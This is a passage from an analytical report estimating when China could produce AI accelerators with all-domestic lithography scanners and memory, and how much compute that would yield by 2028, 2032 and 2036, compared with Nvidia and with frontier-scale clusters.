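Huawei can avoid HBM by using low-power DRAM (LPDDR), which doesn't need vias or tall stacks. A CXMT wafer of LPDDR would hold more than three times as many bits as one of HBM, or at least 1,170 gigabytes, which is enough for nine Ascend 950PRs with 128 gigabytes each. Meeting Huawei's target of 750,000 of these chips would take about 8,500 wafers a month including packaging losses, or 2 to 3% of CXMT's capacity.

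Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, but Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own kind of HBM, and Tom's Hardware also calls it HBM. The chip's specifications and price both support Epoch AI's inference. The 950DT gets about 1 terabyte per second from each HBM stack, so 128 gigabytes of the same memory would deliver more than 5 terabytes per second, but the 950PR reaches only 1.6. Mint reports that a 950PR card costs just over 80,000 yuan, while Huawei has quoted more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card with the same logic die. The scarcity of HBM probably explains much of the difference in price.

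The loss in performance depends on how often a chip can reuse the data it reads. To keep its arithmetic units busy at about 1,000 teraflops, the 950PR has to do 625 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 250 for the 950DT. In a language model with one-byte weights, each weight takes part in two operations per token. The 950PR therefore has to process at least 313 tokens each time it reads the weights, and the 950DT at least 125.

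Processing a prompt of a few thousand tokens easily meets either requirement, but generating an answer one token at a time doesn't. If a chip has to read 80 gigabytes of weights for every token, the 950PR can give a single user at most 20 tokens per second, and the 950DT at most 50. When a chip serves hundreds of users together, each read of the weights produces a token for every user. But the chip must still read each conversation's stored data separately, so long conversations remain slow.

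Low-bandwidth chips are therefore useful for processing prompts and for training on large batches of existing text. They are much weaker at reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating many attempts at a task. SemiAnalysis notes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating these attempts, which is one reason it considers LPDDR unsuitable for leading models. A developer could pair the two kinds of chip, using 950PRs for prompts and 950DTs for answers, but would still need some HBM.

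Huawei plans to sell the 960PR from the third quarter of 2027. ServerNews gives its memory bandwidth as 2.4 terabytes per second, a quarter of the 960DT's, although Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would rely on slower memory. If the 960PR has the same arithmetic speed as the 960DT, it would have to do more than 800 operations per byte to run at full speed, so it would suit an even narrower range of work than the 950PR.

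LPDDR also saves scanner time in an all-domestic supply chain. The memory for a 950PR takes about 2.2 immersion passes, compared with five for a 950DT, so the same eight Chinese scanners could support more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs. CXMT would still have to print the DRAM with Chinese scanners, but a first all-domestic accelerator would be considerably easier to build with LPDDR than with HBM.

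## Arrival dates, from precedent and expert forecasts

Aishengna has reportedly begun building immersion scanners, but it could be many years before Chinese fabs use such machines to make 7 nm-class chips in quantity. The most detailed public forecast, which AI Futures Project published in June 2026 with the online publication The Substrate, puts that in the mid-2030s. It is based on how long the same steps took ASML and its customers.

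### The base-rate forecast

AI Futures Project forecasts when large-scale commercial use will begin for Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm-class chips and Chinese EUV scanners that can make 5 nm-class chips. A scanner that prints a few working chips under controlled conditions doesn't count.

The forecast uses two methods, each of which gives an early and a late date. The industry method takes the number of years between the start of a technology's development worldwide and its commercial maturity, and adds them to the year China began developing it. The product method matches the best Chinese machine to the ASML machine it most resembles, and adds the number of years ASML and its customers needed from that point.

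| Method | Precedent | Gap in years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Immersion, industry, early | Nikon's first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry, late | ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF scanner (2011) | 2038 |
| Immersion, product, early | ASML's 2007 machines to its NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
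| Immersion, product, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | American EUV research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | American EUV research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Start of serious commercial effort (2021) | 2044 |
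| EUV, product, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Chinese EUV prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Chinese EUV prototype (2025) | 2039 |

AI Futures Project treats the midpoint of each range as the median, which gives about 2035 for immersion by either method. The ends of each range come from different choices of dates, so they don't indicate how likely the true date is to fall outside the range. Tom's Hardware nonetheless reported in a headline that China would complete its first viable 7 nm-capable scanner "by 2038".

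### The weakness of a single precedent

Both methods rely heavily on ASML's history, and three of the four immersion calculations end with TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, so their agreement on 2035 is weak confirmation. ASML also succeeded at EUV, while Nikon and Canon worked on it for years and never sold a production machine. The EUV dates therefore estimate when China will succeed if it succeeds at all. This matters less for immersion, which Nikon also mastered.

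The industry method is sensitive to its starting dates. The 2032 result compares different kinds of events, because Nikon had already delivered a working tool in 1988, while SMEE was a new company in 2002. The 2038 result uses the first KrF scanner in both cases, but SMEE soon discontinued its machine for lack of interest. Counting from the KrF order that SMEE won in December 2025 would give 2052, which is implausible because another Chinese company is already building immersion scanners, so SMEE's history is a poor guide to the whole Chinese industry.

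The product method depends on fewer doubtful dates. Its main uncertainty is how good the 2025 prototype was. If the prototype resembled ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009, as the Financial Times suggested, rather than the 2007 machines, the range moves two years earlier, to 2031–2034.

The end date may also be later than China would need. TSMC had to develop a 7 nm process while its toolmaker was still improving the scanners. SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on Dutch scanners, so it could skip part of that work, although it would have to retune every critical layer for a Chinese scanner.

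### Reasons to expect a faster or slower pace

To reach large-scale 7 nm-class production on its own scanners by 2028, China would have to do in three years what took ASML and TSMC eight to 11 years. If China took half as long as they did, it would get there in 2029 or 2030. If it took two-thirds as long, that would be between 2030 and 2032.

Chinese engineers know which designs work. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and a Chinese team can skip that experiment. They have an even bigger advantage in immersion lithography, because they can take apart scanners that Chinese fabs already own. According to AI Futures Project, hackers from China have also broken into ASML several times. A former employee took trade secrets to China, although ASML said the loss was probably not material to its business.

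Stolen files are less useful without people who know how to apply them. In a 2021 survey by CSET, seven semiconductor experts rated a shortage of skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They gave skilled people about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to machines to inspect combined. Hiring has worked for China before. SMIC became a global competitor after Liang Mong Song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, joined with a team of engineers.

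State money removes another delay. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before investing in parts for an unproven machine, whereas Chinese suppliers can draw on a national chip fund that plans to spend $48 billion in its third phase. AI tools may also help, particularly with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some physical experiments. But engineers would still have to test lenses, resists and lasers on real equipment, and AI Futures Project considers the size of AI's effect very uncertain.

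The main reason to expect a slower pace is that many Chinese suppliers have little commercial experience, whereas Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf led their fields before they worked on EUV.

Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic scanners. In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics rather than industrial engineers had verified the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one. ASML's customers were far more committed. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all invested in the company, and the TSMC director responsible for EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team". Even a willing Chinese fab might be a less useful partner, because when yields are already low, engineers will find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a defect.

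A complete ban on ASML's sales and service would make fabs less reluctant to adopt domestic tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the proposed MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing tools (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a reason to oppose the Act because it has sales to lose, but the effect Dassen describes is plausible. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* relays the argument that Chinese companies forced to maintain ASML's machines themselves would learn much of what they need to build their own.

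Chinese immersion scanners are somewhat more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than in 2035 or later. The advantages probably outweigh the obstacles, because the design is two decades old, many working examples exist, and SMIC has a strong reason to cooperate. An all-domestic scanner could take longer, since Aishengna would still have to replace any foreign parts.

### Whether the July 2026 production report refutes the forecast

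A month after the forecast, The Information reported plans for about 25 Chinese immersion scanners by the end of 2027. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because commercial 7 nm-class production can begin years after the first scanners ship. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume 14 years after ASML shipped its first immersion scanner.

AI Futures Project had already allowed for a production machine in 2027 and expected it to resemble the NXT:1950i. ASML and TSMC needed six to nine years to get from that model to the two end points in the product method. Counting from 2027 gives 2033 to 2036, the same as the original range. If the machines built in 2026 are already that good, the range becomes 2032 to 2035, only one year earlier.

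Counting 14 years from Aishengna's first shipments gives 2040, which is probably too pessimistic because a scanner that prints 28 nm-class features is well ahead of ASML's first immersion model.

The plans for the new machines also fall well short of the milestone. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes only a move towards "limited commercial deployment". AI Futures Project had named adoption by Chinese chipmakers as one of the most valuable signs to watch, so the reported plan to supply three chipmakers is modest evidence for an earlier date. The evidence would be much stronger if a 7 nm-class chip were on sale and SMIC had printed its critical layers on Chinese scanners.

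For AI chips, though, large-scale commercial production may be a stricter milestone than necessary. Huawei's logic dies need so few scanners that a small subsidised line could make a significant number of them some years earlier, provided the scanners were accurate enough.

### Other forecasts and their wording

Many of the public forecasts that seem to disagree by a decade or more are about different events. The experts in CSET's 2021 survey estimated when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, but a fab that cannot buy from ASML needs only a working scanner, even if it isn't competitive. The survey also predates the October 2022 American export controls, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

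The think tank RAND runs a forecasting project that has covered Chinese lithography. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people, has covered it too. AI Futures Project finds both useful but sensitive to wording. For example, Metaculus's question about when China will manufacture EUV equipment depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which one prototype might satisfy many years before a fab could use such machines in volume.

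Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have "fully indigenized" DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. ASML had pre-commercial EUV tools from 2006 to 2019, so the term could describe almost any stage of development. The DUV prediction is stricter about parts than AI Futures Project's milestone, but it doesn't specify 7 nm-class capability or large-scale use. If China had an all-domestic 28 nm-class scanner in 2030 and large-scale 7 nm-class production in 2035, both forecasts would be right.

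ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Christophe Fouquet, the current chief executive, gave the same figure in a November 2026 podcast, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He was describing how far China's advanced chip technology lags without EUV, but the headline presented the figure as the distance to a Chinese EUV scanner. The lag doesn't give an arrival date, and its length depends on what is measured. SMIC was only about five years behind TSMC in getting 7 nm-class chips into phones, though it relied on imported tools.

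Fouquet also needs to reassure investors. On the October 2026 earnings call, he called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. Dassen gave his warning about the MATCH Act the same day. The two statements are compatible, but both suit ASML's interests.

Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor division, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for Chinese EUV, which would mean about 2041, though he also said that China's progress is hard to quantify. He knows the optics, the hardest part of the problem, but he has a commercial interest. Analysts at the bank UBS expect it to take at least a decade. Kyriasoglou and Engle report both estimates in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*.

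### A trial 7 nm line by 2030

The Chinese academics and executives who called for an all-domestic 7 nm line proposed it as a goal for the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. Their article in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* calls for China to consolidate a self-controlled 28 nm production chain, achieve stable production at 14 nm, and finish building a 7 nm line and begin trial operation.

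This is a proposal, not an adopted government target. Executives from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC helped write it, and both companies could expect to benefit from the spending. AI Futures Project infers that meeting the target would put large-scale 7 nm-class production in the early 2030s, within its own forecast range. ASML's history suggests a similar date. TSMC's volume production came three years after the NXT:1980Di, and the same interval after a trial in 2030 would give 2033.

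China has missed such targets before. In 2002 a state research programme made SMEE responsible for a dry 193 nm scanner. SMEE fell well short, and the government had to start another programme in 2008. The new proposal's four-year schedule is also ambitious for an industry that hasn't yet shown an all-Chinese line at 28 nm. But a trial line needs only a few scanners and can run with very low yields. If Aishengna's machines achieve the necessary overlay, a trial by 2030 is possible, though it would probably still use some foreign parts.

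### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

EUV machines are much harder to build. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which emits the 13.5 nm light. Glass absorbs that light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. Even a good mirror loses about 30% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections.

*How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* (Potkin, Reuters, December 2025) reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. Two people familiar with the project said former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

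The team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. The prototype also contained export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling EUV and DUV components. Optics remained the main weakness, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. A state institute in Changchun had built a working optical system, but it still needed considerable refinement.

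The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* describes 2028 as the target for starting mass production, a much stronger claim than Potkin's sources made.

AI Futures Project matches the prototype to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 and 2008, but other matches are defensible. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, which was 19 years before TSMC's 5 nm production. Adding those 19 years to 2025 gives 2044. If the Chinese machine were as advanced as ASML's first full prototype of 2010, the result would be 2035. That looks too early because the Chinese prototype relies on salvaged parts, and China cannot build a fleet from second-hand components.

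China may also have a more complete machine to study. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had been diverted. Engineers could learn the shape of each mirror from a whole scanner, but not how to polish one.

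The latest public demonstration came from Langdao Silex, which alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory founded in 2024. In October 2026 it showed an EUV light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts and 90% domestic components, and it hoped to commercialise the technology in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the output with the roughly 10 watts of ASML's demonstration equipment in 2007 and the 125 to 150 watts of its early NXE:3400 production machines. The comparison probably overstates Langdao's progress, because the company seems to measure the light at the plasma, before a mirror has collected it. The company didn't switch the source on at the show, so all its figures are unverified.

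Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks Chinese announcements of EUV progress may be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are futile (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Earlier that year, he said China might demonstrate an EUV system once but was unlikely to have one fit for high-volume production within a decade.

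Tsinghua researchers are also trying to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator, and have reportedly received funding for a test site. Success could shorten the timeline, but a light source is only one part of a scanner. EUV is unlikely to add much to all-domestic output before the late 2030s, so output will depend on immersion scanners until then.

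## A combined estimate of yearly output

All-domestic output in 2028 will probably be zero, because nobody has shown that Aishengna's immersion scanners can print a 7 nm-class chip. If they can, and Aishengna builds the 25 it reportedly plans for 2026 and 2027, China could produce about 700,000 H100e a year, assuming the scanners print both the logic and the memory and match the logic yields SMIC gets on foreign tools. If all 25 made only AI logic, the figure would be about 2.9 million, more than three times Huawei's expected total for 2026.

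### The ceiling for 25 scanners

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Chinese immersion scanners | 25 | Sourced: plans described by two anonymous people |
| Passes per hour | 105 | Assumed, from the speed of a 2010 ASML machine |
| Productive share of the year | 50% | Assumed |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 40 | Sourced: a SemiAnalysis estimate for SMIC's 7 nm class |
| Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | 50 | Calculated from a phone-chip yield that Epoch AI assumes |
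| Logic dies per accelerator | 2 | Sourced: Epoch AI on the Ascend 950 |
| Packages that survive assembly | 80% | Assumed by Epoch AI |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.5 | Calculated from the Ascend 950's specifications |

The scanners make 25 × 105 × 4,380 passes a year, or 11.5 million. At 40 passes per wafer, that is enough for 287,000 wafers, which contain 14.4 million good dies. With two dies per package and a 20% assembly loss, those dies yield 5.7 million accelerators, or 2.9 million H100e.

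Forty exposures fits the American Enterprise Institute's description of about a dozen critical layers, which would need 24 to 48 exposures at two to four per layer. With 35 exposures, the ceiling would be 3.3 million H100e.

The ceiling of 2.9 million H100e applies only if the Chinese scanners are slow and stand idle half the time. Their speed is a guess. If they matched the modern ASML tool in the earlier throughput calculation, 25 of them would support 7.2 million H100e.

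There may also be fewer than 25 scanners. Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026) describes a plan to raise yearly production to about 20 machines by the end of 2027, which could mean that the factory reaches that rate only in December. If production rose steadily from five a year to that rate, Aishengna would build 12 or 13 machines in 2027, for a total of 17 or 18.

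The calculation also leaves out some silicon. Epoch AI discusses a purported photograph of the 950PR that seems to show separate input/output dies next to the logic. SMIC could probably make those on an older process, but they would still take some scanner time.

### Lowering the inputs one at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing about the ceiling and leaves the rest alone. All the changed values are assumptions.

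| Change | H100e per year |
|---|---:|
| None | 2.9 million |
| 40% of packages fail assembly instead of 20% | 2.2 million |
| 17 or 18 scanners instead of 25 | 2.0 million |
| 60 exposures per wafer instead of 40 | 1.9 million |
| Scanners productive for a quarter of the year instead of half | 1.4 million |
| Half of all scanner time goes to phone chips and other products | 1.4 million |
| The same scanners also print low-power memory (LPDDR) | 1.2 million |
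| Twice the defect density, so 18 good dies per wafer instead of 50 | 1.0 million |
| The same scanners also print HBM | 0.7 million |
| Scanners cannot align 7 nm-class layers | 0 |

Several of these changes could easily happen together. If all of them happened except LPDDR and the complete failure in the last row, yearly output would be about 50,000 H100e, less than 2% of the ceiling.

The last row is an extreme case, because poor overlay could ruin only some of the dies. If misalignment at each of the 40 exposures independently spoiled 1% of the dies, two-thirds would survive and the ceiling would fall to 1.9 million H100e. At 3% per exposure it would fall to about 850,000, and at 5% to 370,000. A moderate weakness in the scanner could therefore reduce output as much as losing most of the fleet.

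For comparison, ASML (2017) advertised an on-product overlay of 2.5 nm between its immersion and EUV machines for 7 and 5 nm-class production. The reported overlay error of SMEE's KrF machine is 15 nm, though that machine prints much coarser features.

The ceiling estimate also assumes an optimistic yield, because the figure comes from a line with foreign etchers, deposition tools and inspection tools. Doubling the defect density is a guess at the effect of replacing all of these with domestic tools. The true effect could be much larger at first, or smaller after some years of practice.

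### Sharing scanners between logic and memory

If Aishengna divided its scanners evenly among SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, each would get about eight. SMIC's eight could make enough logic for 920,000 H100e at the yields used in the ceiling. CXMT's eight could make enough HBM for only 290,000, even if they made nothing else and achieved the yield SemiAnalysis models for CXMT's imported tools. Memory would therefore limit the total to 290,000 H100e, and more than two-thirds of SMIC's dies would have no memory.

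A government that controlled all 25 scanners could produce more accelerators. Packaging losses raise the number of immersion passes needed per Ascend 950DT from 1.6 to 2 for logic and, assuming 20 passes per memory wafer, from 5 to 6.25 for HBM. The best division is then about 19 scanners for memory and six for logic, which would yield 1.4 million accelerators a year, or 700,000 H100e.

If logic defects doubled and HBM yield halved, the requirement would rise to 5.6 passes for logic and 12.5 for memory. The same 25 scanners would then support about 320,000 H100e. Huawei could avoid HBM by making 950PRs with LPDDR. This would raise output by 60 to 75%, but those chips are slow at generating text.

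Logic yield matters much less when the scanners also have to make memory. A drop from 50 to 18 good dies per wafer cuts the logic-only ceiling by 64% but the combined figure by only 30%. Halving the HBM yield cuts the combined figure by 43%.

### Cases for 2028, 2032 and 2036

The cases below count only scanners that have Chinese critical parts and can print both 7 nm-class logic and CXMT's DRAM. "Qualifying scanners" is the average number operating while the wafers for that year's output are being started. This timing matters in the early years because the production cycle is long. *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018) allows about a day and a half per exposure, or more than four months for a process with 87 masks.

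Every case assumes that half of the scanner time goes to AI chips and that the government splits this half optimally between logic and HBM. The accelerator is always a 950DT, which counts as 0.5 H100e.

| Year | Case | Qualifying scanners | Passes per scanner per year | Good logic dies per wafer | Good HBM stacks per wafer | H100e per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2028 | Low | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
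| 2028 | Middle | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2028 | High | 10 | 0.46 million | 18 | 8 | 60,000 |
| 2032 | Low | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2032 | Middle | 30 | 0.46 million | 18 | 8 | 190,000 |
| 2032 | High | 100 | 0.46 million | 50 | 16 | 1.4 million |
| 2036 | Low | 10 | 0.46 million | 18 | 8 | 60,000 |
| 2036 | Middle | 150 | 0.46 million | 50 | 16 | 2.1 million |
| 2036 | High | 300 | 1.16 million | 50 | 16 | 10.5 million |

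All the scanner counts are judgements. The low and high cases describe outcomes that would be surprising, but no calculation gives them a probability.

The most likely output for 2028 is zero, because China currently makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines, as Tom's Hardware points out, and the first Aishengna scanners reportedly contain Japanese parts. The high case requires Chinese suppliers to replace those parts within about a year and a fab to start printing 7 nm-class wafers almost immediately. It also requires Chinese versions of every other tool on the line.

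The best support for a fast schedule is a forecast by the bank UBS. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS thinks China could produce immersion scanners in high volume between 2028 and 2031. UBS bases this partly on a surge of Chinese patents for light sources and lasers, the subsystem where evidence of a Chinese substitute has been weakest. But patents don't show that a laser works reliably in a fab, and a high-volume immersion scanner might still be a 28 nm-class machine. The forecast is therefore better evidence of how many scanners China could make than of how advanced they would be.

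The middle case for 2032 is a subsidised line that runs before large-scale commercial production begins. AI Futures Project puts the start of large-scale production between 2032 and 2038. The low case follows the later part of that range and has only reached the size of a trial line by 2036. In the middle case, Aishengna or its rivals have put about 30 good machines a year into service since 2031, and SMIC and CXMT have raised their yields to the level they get on imported tools.

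The high case for 2036 needs 300 scanners as productive as modern ASML ones. AI Futures Project thinks demand for Chinese scanners could exceed 100 a year, so a successful maker could build 300 in three years. ASML made 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Hartware. It plans a 30% expansion in 2027 and is investigating a further 30% for 2028, Tom's Hardware reports. With both expansions, it could make roughly 220 a year.

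Money probably wouldn't prevent the high case. TrendForce puts the price of an ASML immersion scanner at nearly $90 million, so 300 would cost nearly $27 billion. TrendForce also reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese fabs will spend $60.7 billion on equipment in 2028 alone. Memory would be harder to supply, since the high case requires about 550,000 HBM wafers a month. That is close to the 600,000 in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, which allows foreign tools.

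Every case assumes the 950DT, which looks pessimistic for 2036, but SMIC's process limits how much later chips can improve. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase transistor density by only 20%. Putting more silicon in each package doesn't increase the compute per wafer.

Output could rise more if chips used less memory per unit of computing power. The 950DT has 192 gigabytes of memory per H100e, while the future Ascend 980 that Epoch AI assumes has 96. At the 980's ratio, the middle case for 2036 would rise from 2.1 million H100e to 3.4 million, though the chips would often be idle until data arrived.

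### The input that matters most

The number of qualifying scanners affects the result most. In 2036 the high case is about 165 times the low case. That ratio comes from multiplying a factor of 30 for the number of scanners, 2.5 for their speed and operating hours, and 2.2 for yields.

This number depends on both Aishengna's factory and its suppliers. If the company builds 100 excellent scanners with Japanese lasers, the strict all-domestic count is still zero, although China would have much more capacity. If a Chinese supplier then made a good laser, all the new machines could qualify, so all-domestic output could jump within a year or two instead of growing smoothly.

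Once the scanners qualify, memory supply affects output the most. If a memory wafer takes 40 immersion passes instead of the assumed 20, the middle estimate for 2036 falls from 2.1 million H100e to 1.2 million. If a logic wafer takes 60 passes instead of 40, the estimate falls only to 1.9 million. Measuring how many passes CXMT's DRAM needs would improve the estimate more than a better figure for SMIC's logic yield.

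### Accelerators on older processes

China could also make AI chips on a 14 or 28 nm-class process instead of a 7 nm-class one. These older processes need fewer exposures and tolerate more misalignment, so an all-domestic line could start earlier. But each wafer would deliver much less compute, and each operation would take more energy.

Nvidia's V100 of 2017 shows roughly what such a chip could do. TSMC made it on a 12 nm process, in the same generation as 14 and 16 nm. According to Nvidia's specifications, the module draws 300 watts and its single 815 mm² die performs 125 trillion FP16 operations a second. That is about one-eighth of the H100's 989 trillion.

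An Ascend 950 has almost the same area of logic in its two dies but does four times as much arithmetic. Most of the difference comes from the manufacturing process. According to AnandTech's *Beyond 10 nm at TSMC*, TSMC's first 7 nm process lets designers cut the area of a 16 nm chip by 70%. The 12 nm process is an optical shrink of the 16 nm one and reduces area by about 10%, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. A 7 nm chip therefore holds three times as many transistors in a given area as a 12 nm chip. At that density, a modern design on the 12 nm process might reach about one-sixth of an H100's performance.

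| | 7 nm class | 14 nm class | 28 nm class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100e per 800 mm² of logic | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 (assumed) |
| H100e per wafer, at 50 good 400 mm² dies | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 40 | 20 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| H100e per 1,000 scanner passes | 250 | 125 | 125 |

At equal yields, the 14 nm-class chip delivers half as much compute per scanner pass as the 7 nm-class chip, but yields on Chinese tools would probably differ. If twice the defect density left the 7 nm-class process with 18 good dies per wafer while the older process kept 50, the 7 nm-class chip would deliver only 90 H100e per 1,000 passes, less than the 14 nm-class chip. The older process also delivers more compute per pass if overlay errors spoil more than about 3.4% of the dies at each exposure, because it needs 20 exposures rather than 40. In practice that threshold would be lower,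 because a misalignment that ruins a 7 nm-class layer may not harm a coarser one.

Under these assumptions, going back further to 28 nm would not increase the compute produced per scanner pass, and it would double the number of wafers, packages and other tools needed for the same compute. It makes sense only if Chinese scanners are accurate enough to print one exposure per layer but not more.

The choice of logic process matters less when the scanners also make HBM. With the yields achieved with foreign tools and the same memory per unit of compute, 25 scanners would support 560,000 H100e on the 14 nm class, compared with 700,000 on the 7 nm class. In the middle case for 2032, where 7 nm-class yields are poor, the 14 nm class would give slightly more, at 210,000 H100e compared with 190,000.

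If the scanners can handle 14 nm-class logic but not CXMT's DRAM, China would also need to make its memory on an older process, and each wafer would hold less data.

Energy per operation is power divided by operations per second. For the V100, that is 300 watts ÷ 125 trillion, or 2.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm-class chip that draws 400 watts for 312 trillion operations a second, uses 1.3 picojoules, and the H100 uses 0.7. The process figures imply about the same ratio between the V100 and the A100. AnandTech gives a 60% power saving from 16 nm to 7 nm, and Cadence gives 25% from 16 nm to 12 nm, so a 12 nm chip should use 0.75 ÷ 0.4, or 1.9 times, as much power as a 7 nm one.

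One million H100e would require about 7.9 million V100s, which would draw 2.4 gigawatts before cooling. A100s would draw 1.3 gigawatts for the same compute. China could supply the extra power, which is roughly the output of one large power station. The number of packages could be a greater obstacle, since each needs memory, a circuit board and network links. Two million Ascend 950s would provide the same compute, and a cluster of them would lose less time to communication because it would have about a quarter as many chips.

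Engineers can also improve older processes faster because each wafer takes less time to make. Cadence reported a cycle time of less than a day per layer for 16 nm, while Jones gives a day and a half per exposure. If a 14 nm-class wafer has 60 layers (also an assumption), it would take under two months to make, so engineers could try at least twice as many improvements in a year. China might therefore make its first all-domestic accelerators on a 14 nm-class process even if it intends to move to 7 nm later.

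### Comparison with Nvidia and with Chinese output on foreign tools

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. The ceiling of 2.9 million is 12% of the 2026 figure. The middle case for 2036 is 9% of the 2026 figure and about 2% of the 2028 figure. Even the high case for 2036 is less than half of Nvidia's expected 2026 output, and Nvidia will presumably be producing more by 2036.

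More memory alone would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and will pair each gigabyte with nine times as much compute. If Huawei matched Nvidia's memory supply but not its compute per gigabyte, it would still have only about a ninth of Nvidia's compute.

Chinese output on foreign tools will also stay well ahead of all-domestic output for years. Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100e relies on imported machines and, in part, on foreign dies and memory. In 2028, when the middle case for all-domestic output is zero, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM. If middle-case output grows at a constant rate between 2032 and 2036, it will reach Huawei's 2026 level around 2034.

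Most of the difference comes from the imported scanners. If each of China's 340 imported machines matched the modern tool's 1.16 million passes a year, together they could make about 390 million, nearly 30 times as many as the 30 Chinese-made machines in the middle case for 2032. Many of the imported machines are older and slower, and most are used for other products, but SMIC needs only a small part of the fleet for AI chips.

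Forecasts of rapid growth in Chinese advanced chips usually count chips made with imported tools. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* relays a Goldman Sachs projection that the supply of wafers at 7 nm and below will grow by 46% a year from 2025 to 2035, a 44-fold increase. If that growth started from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at SMIC at the end of 2025, output would reach about 2 million a month and require more than 800 modern ASML scanners. Goldman Sachs must be starting from a much smaller number of wafers, or its projection requires far more scanners than China has. If the United States and its allies stop further imports, Chinese makers would have to supply most of the extra machines, at several times the rate in the middle case.

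## Years needed to accumulate a frontier-scale cluster

In the middle case, cumulative output of all-domestic chips would reach 100,000 H100e during 2032, the first year of production. If every chip went into one cluster, it would match the largest AI site of 2026 by the end of 2034. By then the largest site elsewhere will probably be many times bigger, unless an agreement stops it from growing.

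### Three measures of frontier scale

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which houses chips owned by SpaceXAI, has the most computing power of any AI site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its computing power in August 2026 at about 1.11 million H100e and its IT power, which excludes cooling, at 946 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more power, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranked Colossus 2 first in compute in November.

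Another measure is the largest known training run. Epoch AI gives that as Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for such a run follows from

operations = H100e × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

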